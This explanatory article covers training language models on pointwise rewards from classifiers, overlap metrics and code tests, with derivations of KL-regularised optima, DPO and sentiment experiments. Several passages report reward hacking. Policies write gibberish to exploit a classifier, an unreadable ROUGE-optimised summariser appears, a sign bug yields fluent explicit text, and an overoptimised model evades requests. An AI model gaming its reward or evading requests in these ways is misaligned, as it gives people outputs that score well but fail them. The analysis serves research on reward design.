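# Pointwise rewards from classifiers and automatic tests: sentiment, toxicity and code

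## What a pointwise reward is and when one is ready to hand

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), sampling one, and repeating. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring texts more likely. Developers often already have a suitable scorer, such as a classifier that sorts product reviews into positive and negative, a filter for abusive comments, or the test suite that comes with a programming exercise. Each of these scores one text at a time, and the resulting number is a pointwise reward.

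Using an existing scorer as the reward avoids the need to collect human judgements about the new task. It is risky because people built the scorer to sort existing text, and training uses it to shape what the model writes.

### The training loop and its terms

For example, the prompt x might be the opening of a story, "The door opened and", and the aim might be cheerful continuations. The model samples an output y, "there stood her brother, laughing", and a sentiment classifier gives it a 95% probability of being positive. A second sample, "the room was empty", gets 30%. The update raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. The process then repeats with new prompts and samples. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran this loop for two million outputs per model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

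Reinforcement learning has a simpler setup for language models than for games or robots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with the example of a thermostat that learns when to switch on a heater. Each action changes the room's temperature, which then affects the next decision. With language models, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole output usually counts as a single action with one reward at the end, and the output doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The model has also already learned to write during pretraining, so designers have an existing ability to preserve.

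Hence two names for what is almost the same model. The policy, π(y|x), is the model under training, regarded as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt; it might give the laughing brother a probability of one in a million. The reference model, ρ(y|x), is a saved copy from before this training. If the copy gives the same sentence one chance in a hundred million, training has made the sentence a hundred times likelier. KL divergence averages such changes, on a logarithmic scale, over everything the policy might write:

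KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], summed over all outputs y.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If only two continuations were possible, and the reference model gave each 50% while the policy gave them 90% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.37 nats. Real runs reach much larger divergences. Ziegler and colleagues trained one sentiment policy to a divergence of 10 nats, so its outputs were about 22,000 times more likely, as a geometric mean, under the policy than under the reference model. To limit this drift, designers usually subtract a KL penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, from the reward.

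A classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category, usually with a probability. A sentiment classifier might give "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" a 3% probability of being positive. The logit, log(p/(1−p)), expresses the same probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become logits of 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is tiny as a probability, but as a logit it is about as large as the step from 0.9 to 0.99. Liu's course notes, *Reward Learning*, list the probability, its logarithm and the logit as possible rewards. Ziegler and colleagues used the logit.

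### One output, two outputs, all outputs

A pointwise reward is a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to one output y, given its prompt x, regardless of what else the model wrote. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) contrasts this with the pairwise reward model, which takes two outputs for the same prompt and returns the better one. People seem to find comparing two outputs easier than scoring one. In early trials by Ziegler and colleagues, humans struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, so the team asked its labellers to pick the best of four continuations instead.

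A preference reward model, the scorer at the centre of reinforcement learning from human feedback, learns from comparisons but supplies a pointwise reward, just as a sentiment classifier does. In the usual recipe, as Lambert sets it out, developers add a small layer to a language model so that it returns one number per output, and fit the numbers to the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Under that model, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 3 and 1, for instance, give an 88% chance that the judge picks the first output. Once fitted, the model scores each output separately. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a separate pass through the network for each response as the conventional arrangement.

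A preference score means nothing by itself, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A sentiment logit of 3, however, means that the classifier gives the text a 95% probability of being positive.

*Think Before You Score* (2026), which deals with image generation, gives two practical reasons not to compare outputs all through training. Models that judged pairs, especially smaller ones, often gave contradictory verdicts when the two candidates swapped places, and training on those verdicts would mean contradictory rewards for the same pair. Comparing every pair among 16 outputs also takes 120 verdicts instead of 16 scores. The paper uses pairwise supervision to train the scorer and pointwise scores to train the policy. Pairwise supervision is not reliably better for training a scorer, however. *Pointwise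 or Pairwise* (2026) cites work in which preference training beat regression on values for mathematical reasoning, but also older Atari experiments in which neither did consistently better.

Some requirements apply to a model's outputs as a group. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) imagine a model that writes only about sport and mentions a female character in half of its texts. They express both requirements as averages over the model's outputs, 1.0 for sport and 0.5 for female characters. The average for sport can be 1.0 only if every text is about sport, so a scorer can check that requirement text by text. But a single match report about a male goalkeeper neither meets nor breaks the 0.5 requirement. Khalifa and colleagues call the sport requirement a pointwise constraint and the female-character requirement a distributional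 one.

### What stands behind the score

For sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews marked positive or negative, then used its logit to reward continuations of passages from novels. For most reviews, people would agree on whether the writer was pleased.

A toxicity classifier has the same form, except that training rewards a low probability instead of a high one. The concept also differs, because readers disagree about whether a slur inside a quotation, a reclaimed insult or a harsh political remark counts as toxic. The labels behind the score record some people's answers to this unsettled question.

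For code, the scorer runs the program. If a function should sort a list, the scorer runs it on [3, 1, 2] and a few other inputs, and the reward is 1 if every result matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. The scorer needs no training, but somebody has to write the tests. Automatic checks like this, including those for answers to math problems, are called verifiable rewards, and they have become a standard part of training language models. Lambert traces their use from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that ended with a small stage on about 10,000 prompts, to DeepSeek R1, whose developers made them the basis of large-scale reasoning training.

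Researchers were already training text generators against programmatic scores in 2015. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used BLEU as a reward for translation and ROUGE-2 for summarisation. Both count the runs of consecutive words that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU measures the share of the output's runs, up to four words long, that appear in the reference, and penalises brevity. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word runs that appear in the output. These rewards are still pointwise because they compare the output with a reference that comes with the prompt, not with a second output from the model.

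BLEU's designers meant it for grading a whole corpus, and it behaves badly on single sentences, so *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used a per-sentence measure, GLEU, as the reward during training instead. GLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and takes the smaller of two fractions: matches divided by all runs in the output, and matches divided by all runs in the reference. For the output "the cat slept" and the reference "the cat slept soundly", the fractions are 6/6 and 6/10, so GLEU is 0.6.

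Training on GLEU raised the BLEU score of the combined English–French system from 40.35 to 41.16. On a scale from 0 to 6, human raters gave the system 4.46 before this training and 4.44 after. This is weak evidence of a mismatch between BLEU and human judgment, since the raters saw only 500 examples and the gain in BLEU was small. Still, it led the team to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

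*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) reports a starker result on news articles. The model trained with supervised learning scored 35.49 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference summary. The model trained with a mixture of supervised and reinforcement learning scored 36.90, and the one trained with reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone scored 39.08. Yet human readers found the last model's summaries the least readable.

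### Four conditions

Training against a ready-made pointwise score is straightforward when four things hold:

1. One output, together with its prompt, is enough to show whether the property is present.
2. A cheap scorer for the property exists.
3. The scorer stays accurate on the text that the trained policy will write.
4. Other means secure whatever else the designer wants.

Proportions and variety do not meet the first condition at all. The second condition concerns volume. A run of two million outputs needs two million scores, but the largest human datasets that Ziegler and colleagues collected held about 60,000 labels.

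The third condition causes most of the difficulty. A classifier's accuracy on held-out reviews measures only how well it handles similar text, and Liu warns that a reward can look accurate on a validation set and still fail once a policy starts to maximise it. Suppose that a sentiment classifier misjudges one in a thousand of the reference model's outputs. It is an excellent measuring instrument, but if some of the misjudged outputs get the highest scores of all, training will make them common. For classifiers that recognise a desired goal, Liu's remedy is to keep retraining the classifier on the current policy's outputs, but a ready-made scorer normally stays fixed.

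As for the fourth condition, a sentiment score contains no term for grammar or relevance. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the KL penalty as part of the task definition, with the reward covering style and the penalty covering coherence and topic. The translation and summarisation teams kept some ordinary next-word training for a similar purpose.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei considers a related question, how easily AI can learn a task, and lists five conditions: agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, checks that can run in parallel, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions by degree. Speed and parallelism fall under the second condition above. Low noise comes close to the third, but Wei asks for a tight correlation between check and quality without specifying on which outputs, and the choice of outputs is crucial for a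 learned classifier. The list has nothing like the fourth condition. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. That may well be right about whatever the check covers, but it leaves open what happens to whatever the check misses.

Sentiment meets the first two conditions well, since the mood of a sentence or two is usually clear and a small classifier takes little compute to run. The third is doubtful from the start, because a classifier built for reviews is scoring fiction. The fourth depends almost entirely on the KL penalty.

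Toxicity is harder to score. Some classifiers take little compute to run, but a remark can be abusive or friendly depending on who makes it to whom, and the text may not show that. People also disagree about what counts as toxic, so some of the classifier's errors are present before training begins, and some texts have no agreed label. A policy can also get an excellent score by being bland, so something else has to reward usefulness.

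In principle, code seems best suited to pointwise rewards. A scorer normally needs only the program and its task, and Wei cites test cases with ample coverage as a way to make solutions quick to check. Execution also meets the third condition better than any classifier can, because an interpreter runs a bizarre program by the same rules as an ordinary one. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include, so a program can pass them all and be wrong on every other input. The score also doesn't measure readability or security unless somebody writes checks for them.

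## How a score becomes a training signal

A classifier's scores rank texts from worst to best, but a ranking doesn't determine how often the trained model should write each of them. That depends on the training objective, which weighs the average score against the distance from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, ρ)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's outputs, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves 10 nats away must gain at least one point of average reward to offset the penalty.

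### From one score to one update

In practice, the training program charges the penalty output by output. Ziegler and colleagues train on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The cheerful continuation from the earlier example, "there stood her brother, laughing", has a logit of 2.94. If training has made it a hundred times likelier than it was under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 and the modified reward is 2.48. A continuation that has become less likely gets a small bonus instead.

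REINFORCE, the simplest method for using these numbers, adjusts the parameters to make each sampled output more likely, in proportion to its reward. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. With a baseline of 1, the output about the laughing brother counts for +1.48, and an output with a modified reward of 0.2 counts for −0.8. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Some newer methods calculate the baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more complex method that limits the size of each update.

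The modified reward contains the policy's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the parameters do, and in general that would add a term to the update. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that for the KL penalty this term averages to zero, so the ordinary update is still correct.

### The distribution that training aims at

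Suppose that the policy could be any probability distribution whatever. For a single prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / ρ(y)].

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Add λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the expression, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

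r(y) − β · (log[π(y) / ρ(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log ρ(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every output. Exponentiating both sides gives the optimum:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. So at the optimum, each output's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that depends only on that output's score, then divided by Z(x).

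As with preference scores, adding a constant to every reward has no effect, here because Z(x) cancels it out. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, no matter how high its score is.

A real network can't represent every distribution, so it may be unable to reach this optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that covers this case too. For any policy π,

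J(π) = β · [log Z − KL(π, π\*)].

Since log Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from π\*. Training therefore fits the policy to a particular distribution rather than simply pushing it towards high scores. The designer fixes that distribution by choosing the reference model, the reward and β.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what this target distribution means. They treat the reference model as a prior, meaning a distribution held before some piece of evidence arrives. The evidence is that the text has a certain attribute, such as being inoffensive. Let the reward be r = log p(attribute|y) and set β = 1. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, and the optimum becomes

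π\*(y) = ρ(y) · p(attribute|y) / Z,

which is Bayes' rule. Z is now the probability that a random output of the reference model has the attribute, and π\* is the reference model conditioned on the attribute. One could draw from the same distribution without any training by sampling from the reference model, keeping each text with probability p(attribute|y), and discarding the rest.

This justifies the KL penalty better than caution does. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it in any way among texts that tie for the highest score. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A story generator rewarded for cheerfulness, for example, could end up writing only the most cheerful sentence in English, which nobody wants.

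This reading assumes that the classifier's p is the true probability of the attribute for every text the model might write. Designers also don't always set β to 1. At β = 0.5 the optimum uses p² in place of p, as if two independent readers had both approved the text, and at β = 0.1 it uses p¹⁰. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why, in one large experiment, average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

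However, the Bayesian reading gives a rule for combining scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the chance that a text has both properties if the two judgements are independent. For example, if one text has a 0.90 chance of being good on each of two properties and another has a 0.45 chance on one and 0.99 on the other, their logits have the same sum, so a logit reward scores them equally. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so a log-probability reward favours the more balanced text.

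For a yes/no check, let b(y) be 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Conditioning on a pass gives

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · b(y) / Z.

Failing outputs get zero probability, and passing ones keep their relative probabilities. If the check bans swear words, a clean sentence that was three times as likely as another clean sentence is still three times as likely.

Using b(y) as the reward only approximates this filter. The optimal model then multiplies a passing output's probability by e^(1/β) relative to a failing one's. If the reference model passes 20% of the time, the optimal model passes 40% of the time at β = 1, 93% at β = 0.25 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the optimal model approaches the filtered model.

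Dymetman warns against a very small β, despite this advantage. When a network can't reproduce the filtered distribution exactly, a small β penalizes occasional invalid outputs more than a loss of variety. In his toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid, one candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the three in their original proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the probability. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores better on the objective. Some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty entirely. With a yes/no reward, the objective then gives the same score to a policy that always produces the same right answer and one that varies among a thousand right answers.

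### Why the choice of scale matters

A classifier's probability p, its logarithm and its logit all rank texts in the same order, but using them as rewards leads to different optima. This is because the optimum contains exp(r/β), which depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as their order.

Suppose a hypothetical reference model has only four possible outputs, A to D. For each output, the table gives its probability under the reference model, the classifier's probability p that it is positive, and its probability under the optimum for each of three rewards at β = 1. The last column shows a filter that accepts any text with p above 0.5.

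| Output | Reference model | Classifier's p | Reward log p | Reward p | Reward logit | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The log p column gives the Bayesian posterior. For C, 0.15 × 0.90 is 0.135, and dividing by Z, which is 0.3845, gives 0.35. With p as the reward, the policy changes little because p runs only from 0 to 1. Unless the designer lowers β, the probability of one output relative to another can grow by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. With the logit as the reward, the multiplier is the odds, p/(1−p), which is 9 for C and 99 for D. This raises the probability of D from one in twenty under the reference model to three in four under the optimal policy.

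The logit equals log p − log(1−p), and its second term, −log(1−p), grows without limit as the classifier approaches certainty. A logit reward therefore shifts probability toward whatever text the classifier is most confident about, whether or not the classifier is right. This does little harm beyond the loss of variety if D is a delightful sentence, but D could also be a heap of words like "wonderful" and "perfect" that the classifier mistakes for a happy story. If the classifier gave D 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the optimal policy under the logit reward would produce D 99.7% of the time, while the optimal policy under log p would still produce it 13% of the time. With log p at β = 1, no text can become more than 1/Z times as likely as it was, which here is 2.6 times.

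Wang and colleagues conclude that log p is the right reward for a scorer trained on single labelled outputs. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies a text's relative probability by about 10 under a logit reward and by about 1.01 under log p, and they doubt that a learned scorer can tell two such texts apart. They also adapted the idea to preference reward models by measuring each output against a reference answer. When they trained a small model to be both helpful and harmless, a separate model judged that the transformed rewards did better than raw ones at every level of KL divergence. This is decent evidence for the principle, but they tested it on preference reward models, not on ready-made classifiers.

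Log p has no lower limit as p approaches 0, so if the classifier gives a good text p = 0.001, training nearly eliminates that text from the model's output. The logit has the same weakness.

### Clamping, normalising and steering β

The crudest remedy for extreme scores is clamping, which cuts off the reward at chosen limits. If logits are capped at 3, the training program treats every p above 0.953 as 0.953. In the four-output example, D's share of the optimum then falls from 0.74 to 0.37. Texts above the limit keep the proportions that the reference model gave them, so clamping also removes the reward for any real difference in quality among them.

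*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) tests a softer version, which damps rewards above a threshold and steepens the penalties below it. The steeper penalties mattered more. Without them, the model began evading requests and its helpfulness dropped severely. Removing the damping made the model slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. So limiting high rewards was not enough on its own, at least for the preference scores in that experiment.

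Normalising gives the rewards a standard mean and spread. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned preference rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs. Shifting the mean doesn't affect the optimum, and dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to changing β. In the four-output example, the logits have a standard deviation of about 2, so normalising them has roughly the same effect as doubling β, and D's share falls to 0.36. After normalising, a given β has roughly the same effect from one scorer to the next. Normalising doesn't cap the reward, so a text with an extreme logit still gets an extreme reward.

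*InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its rank among the reference model's outputs for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since p, log p and the logit give the same ranking, they become the same reward. This removes the problem of choosing a scale, but it discards the absolute values of the classifier's probabilities, so a prompt's best continuation gets a top rank whether its p is 0.2 or 0.99.

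Even with a fixed scale, choosing β is awkward. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the divergence they wanted and let a controller adjust β:

e = clip[(KL(π, ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2]

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

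The clip function limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15, the relative error is 0.5. The controller cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 10.5 nats, β would rise by 0.5%. Below the target, β falls and the policy can move more freely. Because no update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes 35 updates, and one noisy measurement can't destabilize the run. The team set a target of 6 nats for vivid description, lower than the target for sentiment.

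A controller fixes how far the policy moves from the reference model, but the reward still determines the direction. In the four-output example, the log p optimum lies 0.35 nats from the reference model. Raising β to about 2.8 brings the logit optimum to the same distance, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.23. D still gets 1.8 times its probability under log p, and A, the plainly negative text, keeps 0.20 instead of 0.13. At equal distance, then, the logit adds more probability to the texts that already scored best and removes less from the bad ones than log p does.

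### Best-of-n sampling

A designer can also use a score without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n outputs for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

How far this moves the output distribution depends mainly on n. Place the reference model's outputs on a scale u from 0 to 1 according to their rank by score. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, but the best of n samples falls at u with density n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n−1) · E[log u]. Under this density E[log u] is −1/n, so the divergence is

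log n − (n−1)/n.

At n = 16 this comes to about 1.84 nats. The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. Real models have a finite set of outputs of any given length, and for them the formula is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it alongside bounds for other measures of divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and shows cases where the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. In the four-output example, best-of-16 returns D 56% of the time and C 41%, for a true divergence of 1.70 nats. The true divergence cannot exceed 3.0 nats at any n, since that is the divergence of a policy that always writes D.

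Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the choice between p, log p and logit makes no difference. It also can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. Training lacks this safeguard, and with a logit reward there is no cap at all. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high score to a text that the reference model writes once in a million samples. Best-of-16 will return that text at most 16 times in a million, however high its score.

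The drawback is the amount of computation. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching the 10 nats of the sentiment runs would take about 60,000 samples. The model itself never improves, so the user has to repeat this sampling for every answer.

### Turning scores into preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does change the model, but it needs no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimum derived above and solve it for the reward:

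r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the Z(x) terms cancel. For a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, that leaves a loss containing nothing but probabilities that a program can calculate:

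−log σ(β · log[π(y₁|x)/ρ(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₂|x)/ρ(y₂|x)]).

Minimising it makes the preferred output likelier, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one.

DPO was designed for human comparisons, but a pointwise scorer can supply the pairs. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) describe the method in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, following Rafailov and colleagues' own sentiment experiment. The model writes several continuations of each prompt, and the classifier scores them. Whenever two continuations have different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred output and the other the rejected one. Four continuations yield up to six pairs.

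Scoring finishes before training starts and covers only text that the starting model wrote. This helps with the third condition for a pointwise reward, that the scorer be accurate on the text it has to judge, because the policy can't discover by trial and error which text the classifier misjudges, as it can in reinforcement learning. But if training moves the policy towards a new kind of text, the scores won't show it.

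Converting to preference pairs also discards much of the information in the scores. A pair with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 is recorded the same way as one with 0.51 and 0.49. The absolute scores are lost too, so the less toxic of two vile replies is marked as preferred, just as a courteous reply is when paired with a vile one. Tied outputs are dropped, so a yes/no check provides no pairs for prompts where all the samples pass or all fail.

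The recipe also discards the size of the gap between two rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73% of comparisons, but in the recipe it wins every time. The training loss for such a pair keeps falling as the two outputs' probabilities move apart, so nothing in the data indicates when the gap matches the scores. Drawing each winner at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability, would preserve the size of the gap on average but make the labels noisier.

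Amini and colleagues instead put the score gap back into the loss by subtracting an offset inside σ, so that the preferred output has to lead by a margin that grows with the difference in scores. In their main experiments, the offset is the logarithm of that difference. At the start of training, plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the offset, a score difference of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.05 and a difference of 1.9 gets about 0.66 (their sentiment scores run from 0 to 2). Pairs with nearly equal scores, where the classifier's ordering is least reliable, therefore contribute little to the update.

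The offset made the most difference when there was less data. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs built from a toxicity classifier's scores, plain DPO left the model about as toxic as before, while DPO with the offset cut toxicity almost by half. At 10,000 pairs, the two methods were much closer.

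## Sentiment control: the experiments with a known reward

To measure how well a training method maximises a reward, researchers need a reward they can compute for any text. Human judgement doesn't allow this, because researchers have to buy labels a few thousand at a time. A sentiment classifier always gives the same text the same score and costs almost nothing to run, so sentiment became a standard test task for training methods.

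### A review classifier in place of a person

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train language models on human choices, but first tested their method with a classifier in place of people. The classifier was a small six-layer network trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. The policy was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained further on a collection of books. It read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. The classifier then scored the excerpt and continuation together.

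They trained some policies directly on the classifier's logit. For others, they used the classifier to simulate a labeller who picked the most positive of four continuations. They fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the policy on the reward model's scores. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, these policies reached nearly the same average logit as the directly trained ones. So the choices alone were enough to recover the reward, at least when the chooser was perfectly consistent. The team's hired labellers were much less consistent. When they later picked the most positive of four continuations, any two of them agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

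Since the reward was known, the team could also estimate how good the best possible policy would be. As the previous section showed, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). They sampled many continuations from the reference model, applied those weights, and took the weighted average of the logits. After two million training continuations, the trained policies still fell well short of the estimated optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only for small divergences, because the reference model too rarely produces the texts that a distant policy typically writes.

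The team also removed the KL penalty, and the policy then produced gibberish. Its continuations of three unrelated excerpts all began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many outputs, made the gibberish more varied, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Outputs from both policies had an average classifier logit of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

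A rough calculation shows how the penalty prevents this. If the reference model gives each of the 24 tokens in such a string a log probability of about −8, the whole string has a log probability near −200. A policy that writes the string almost every time then incurs a penalty of about 200β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 20, far more than a reward of 8.

### What people preferred

The team then replaced the simulated person with human labellers from Scale AI, who chose the best of four continuations, and trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices. Three labellers compared the resulting policy with the classifier-trained policy on each of 1,024 excerpts. The majority preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts.

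The labellers' instructions suggest why. Labellers had to pick the most "positive and happy" continuation, judging by the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood implied by the events. They also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews has instead learned to predict whether a customer liked a product. Reviews rarely contain characters whose moods differ from the writer's, and their positive or negative labels don't teach the classifier to count cheerful but offensive text as negative.

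The published samples fit this explanation. One excerpt ends with a character named Ailia rising calmly to her feet in front of a man named Gunnar. The classifier-trained policy continued with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," which reads more like a review than a story. The policy trained on human choices wrote that Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back. In another sample, the classifier-trained policy wrote about an unhappy event, in which a boy reports that a friend has been kidnapped.

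However, the human-trained policy also had a formula. Seven of its nine published sentiment samples mention a smile, compared with two of nine for the classifier-trained policy. Although its reward was closer to what the labellers wanted, the human-trained policy still seems to have learned an easy way to earn it.

The 77% figure should also be read with caution, because the same company's labellers supplied the training choices and judged the final test, which favoured the policy trained on their choices. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous", because it shows that the policy fits the labellers' judgements but not that those judgements capture what matters. Their table of human evaluations does not compare the classifier-trained policy with the original model, so the classifier may have been a useful reward, though a worse one than 5,000 human choices.

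Collecting more choices made little difference. The policy trained on 20,000 choices won 52% of its comparisons with the one trained on 5,000. In the rehearsal, it took at least 20,000 answers to come close to direct training. The two results are compatible because the rehearsal measured the exact reward, and a vote among labellers who often disagree is much less precise.

### A flipped sign

While reorganising the code for the same project, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text of the kind that labellers rated lowest. Under the rule about offensive content, labellers had to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent.

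It may seem odd that reversing both signs kept the text fluent. Their account makes sense if the first reversal affected the whole modified reward, r − β · log(π/ρ). Reversing all of it gives −r + β · log(π/ρ). This pays the policy for moving away from the reference model, so the text becomes incoherent. Reversing the penalty a second time gives

−r − β · log(π/ρ).

Training now pushes the policy toward the lowest reward but still penalizes it for departing from natural language. The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(−r/β) instead of the intended exp(r/β).

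The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line. The penalty keeps text close to the reference model's style whatever the reward favours, so the reversed reward still produced fluent pornography, whereas a correctly signed reward had produced nonsense when the penalty was removed. Fluent output is therefore not evidence that the reward is right.

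### From books to film reviews

Four years later, Rafailov and colleagues used sentiment to test DPO, their method for training on preference pairs. They replaced books with film reviews from IMDb, so the classifier now scored text in which writers do say whether they liked something. They first trained the policy, GPT-2-large, on the reviews. They then gave it the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review, which it had to continue positively.

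The experiment used a ready-made sentiment classifier as its reward and treated the classifier's score as the ground truth. The classifier was built on RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text. The policy wrote four completions for each of 25,000 prefixes, and the classifier's scores turned them into about 150,000 preference pairs. The experiment used larger models than the default ones because the defaults wrote poor text and gave "somewhat inaccurate" rewards. A score that is the truth by definition can't be inaccurate, so somebody must have compared scores with texts and disagreed.

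They compared methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence. Reward alone would be misleading, since a policy can gain it by moving far from the reference model, as the gibberish showed. The four-output example from the previous section shows what such a curve looks like at its best. With the classifier's probability p as the reward, lowering β moves the optimal policy along these points:

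| Policy | Average p | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.38 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.59 |

Each further gain in reward requires more divergence than the last. No policy can lie above this ideal curve, so a training method is better the closer it gets to the curve. In real experiments nobody knows the whole curve, so researchers compare methods with each other. They look for the Pareto front, which is the set of points that no other point beats on both reward and divergence.

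Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs with different settings and measured each policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat reinforcement learning with PPO when the reward came from a model fitted to the same pairs. It also beat PPO trained on the classifier's own score, even after the team had normalised the rewards and tuned the settings to help PPO.

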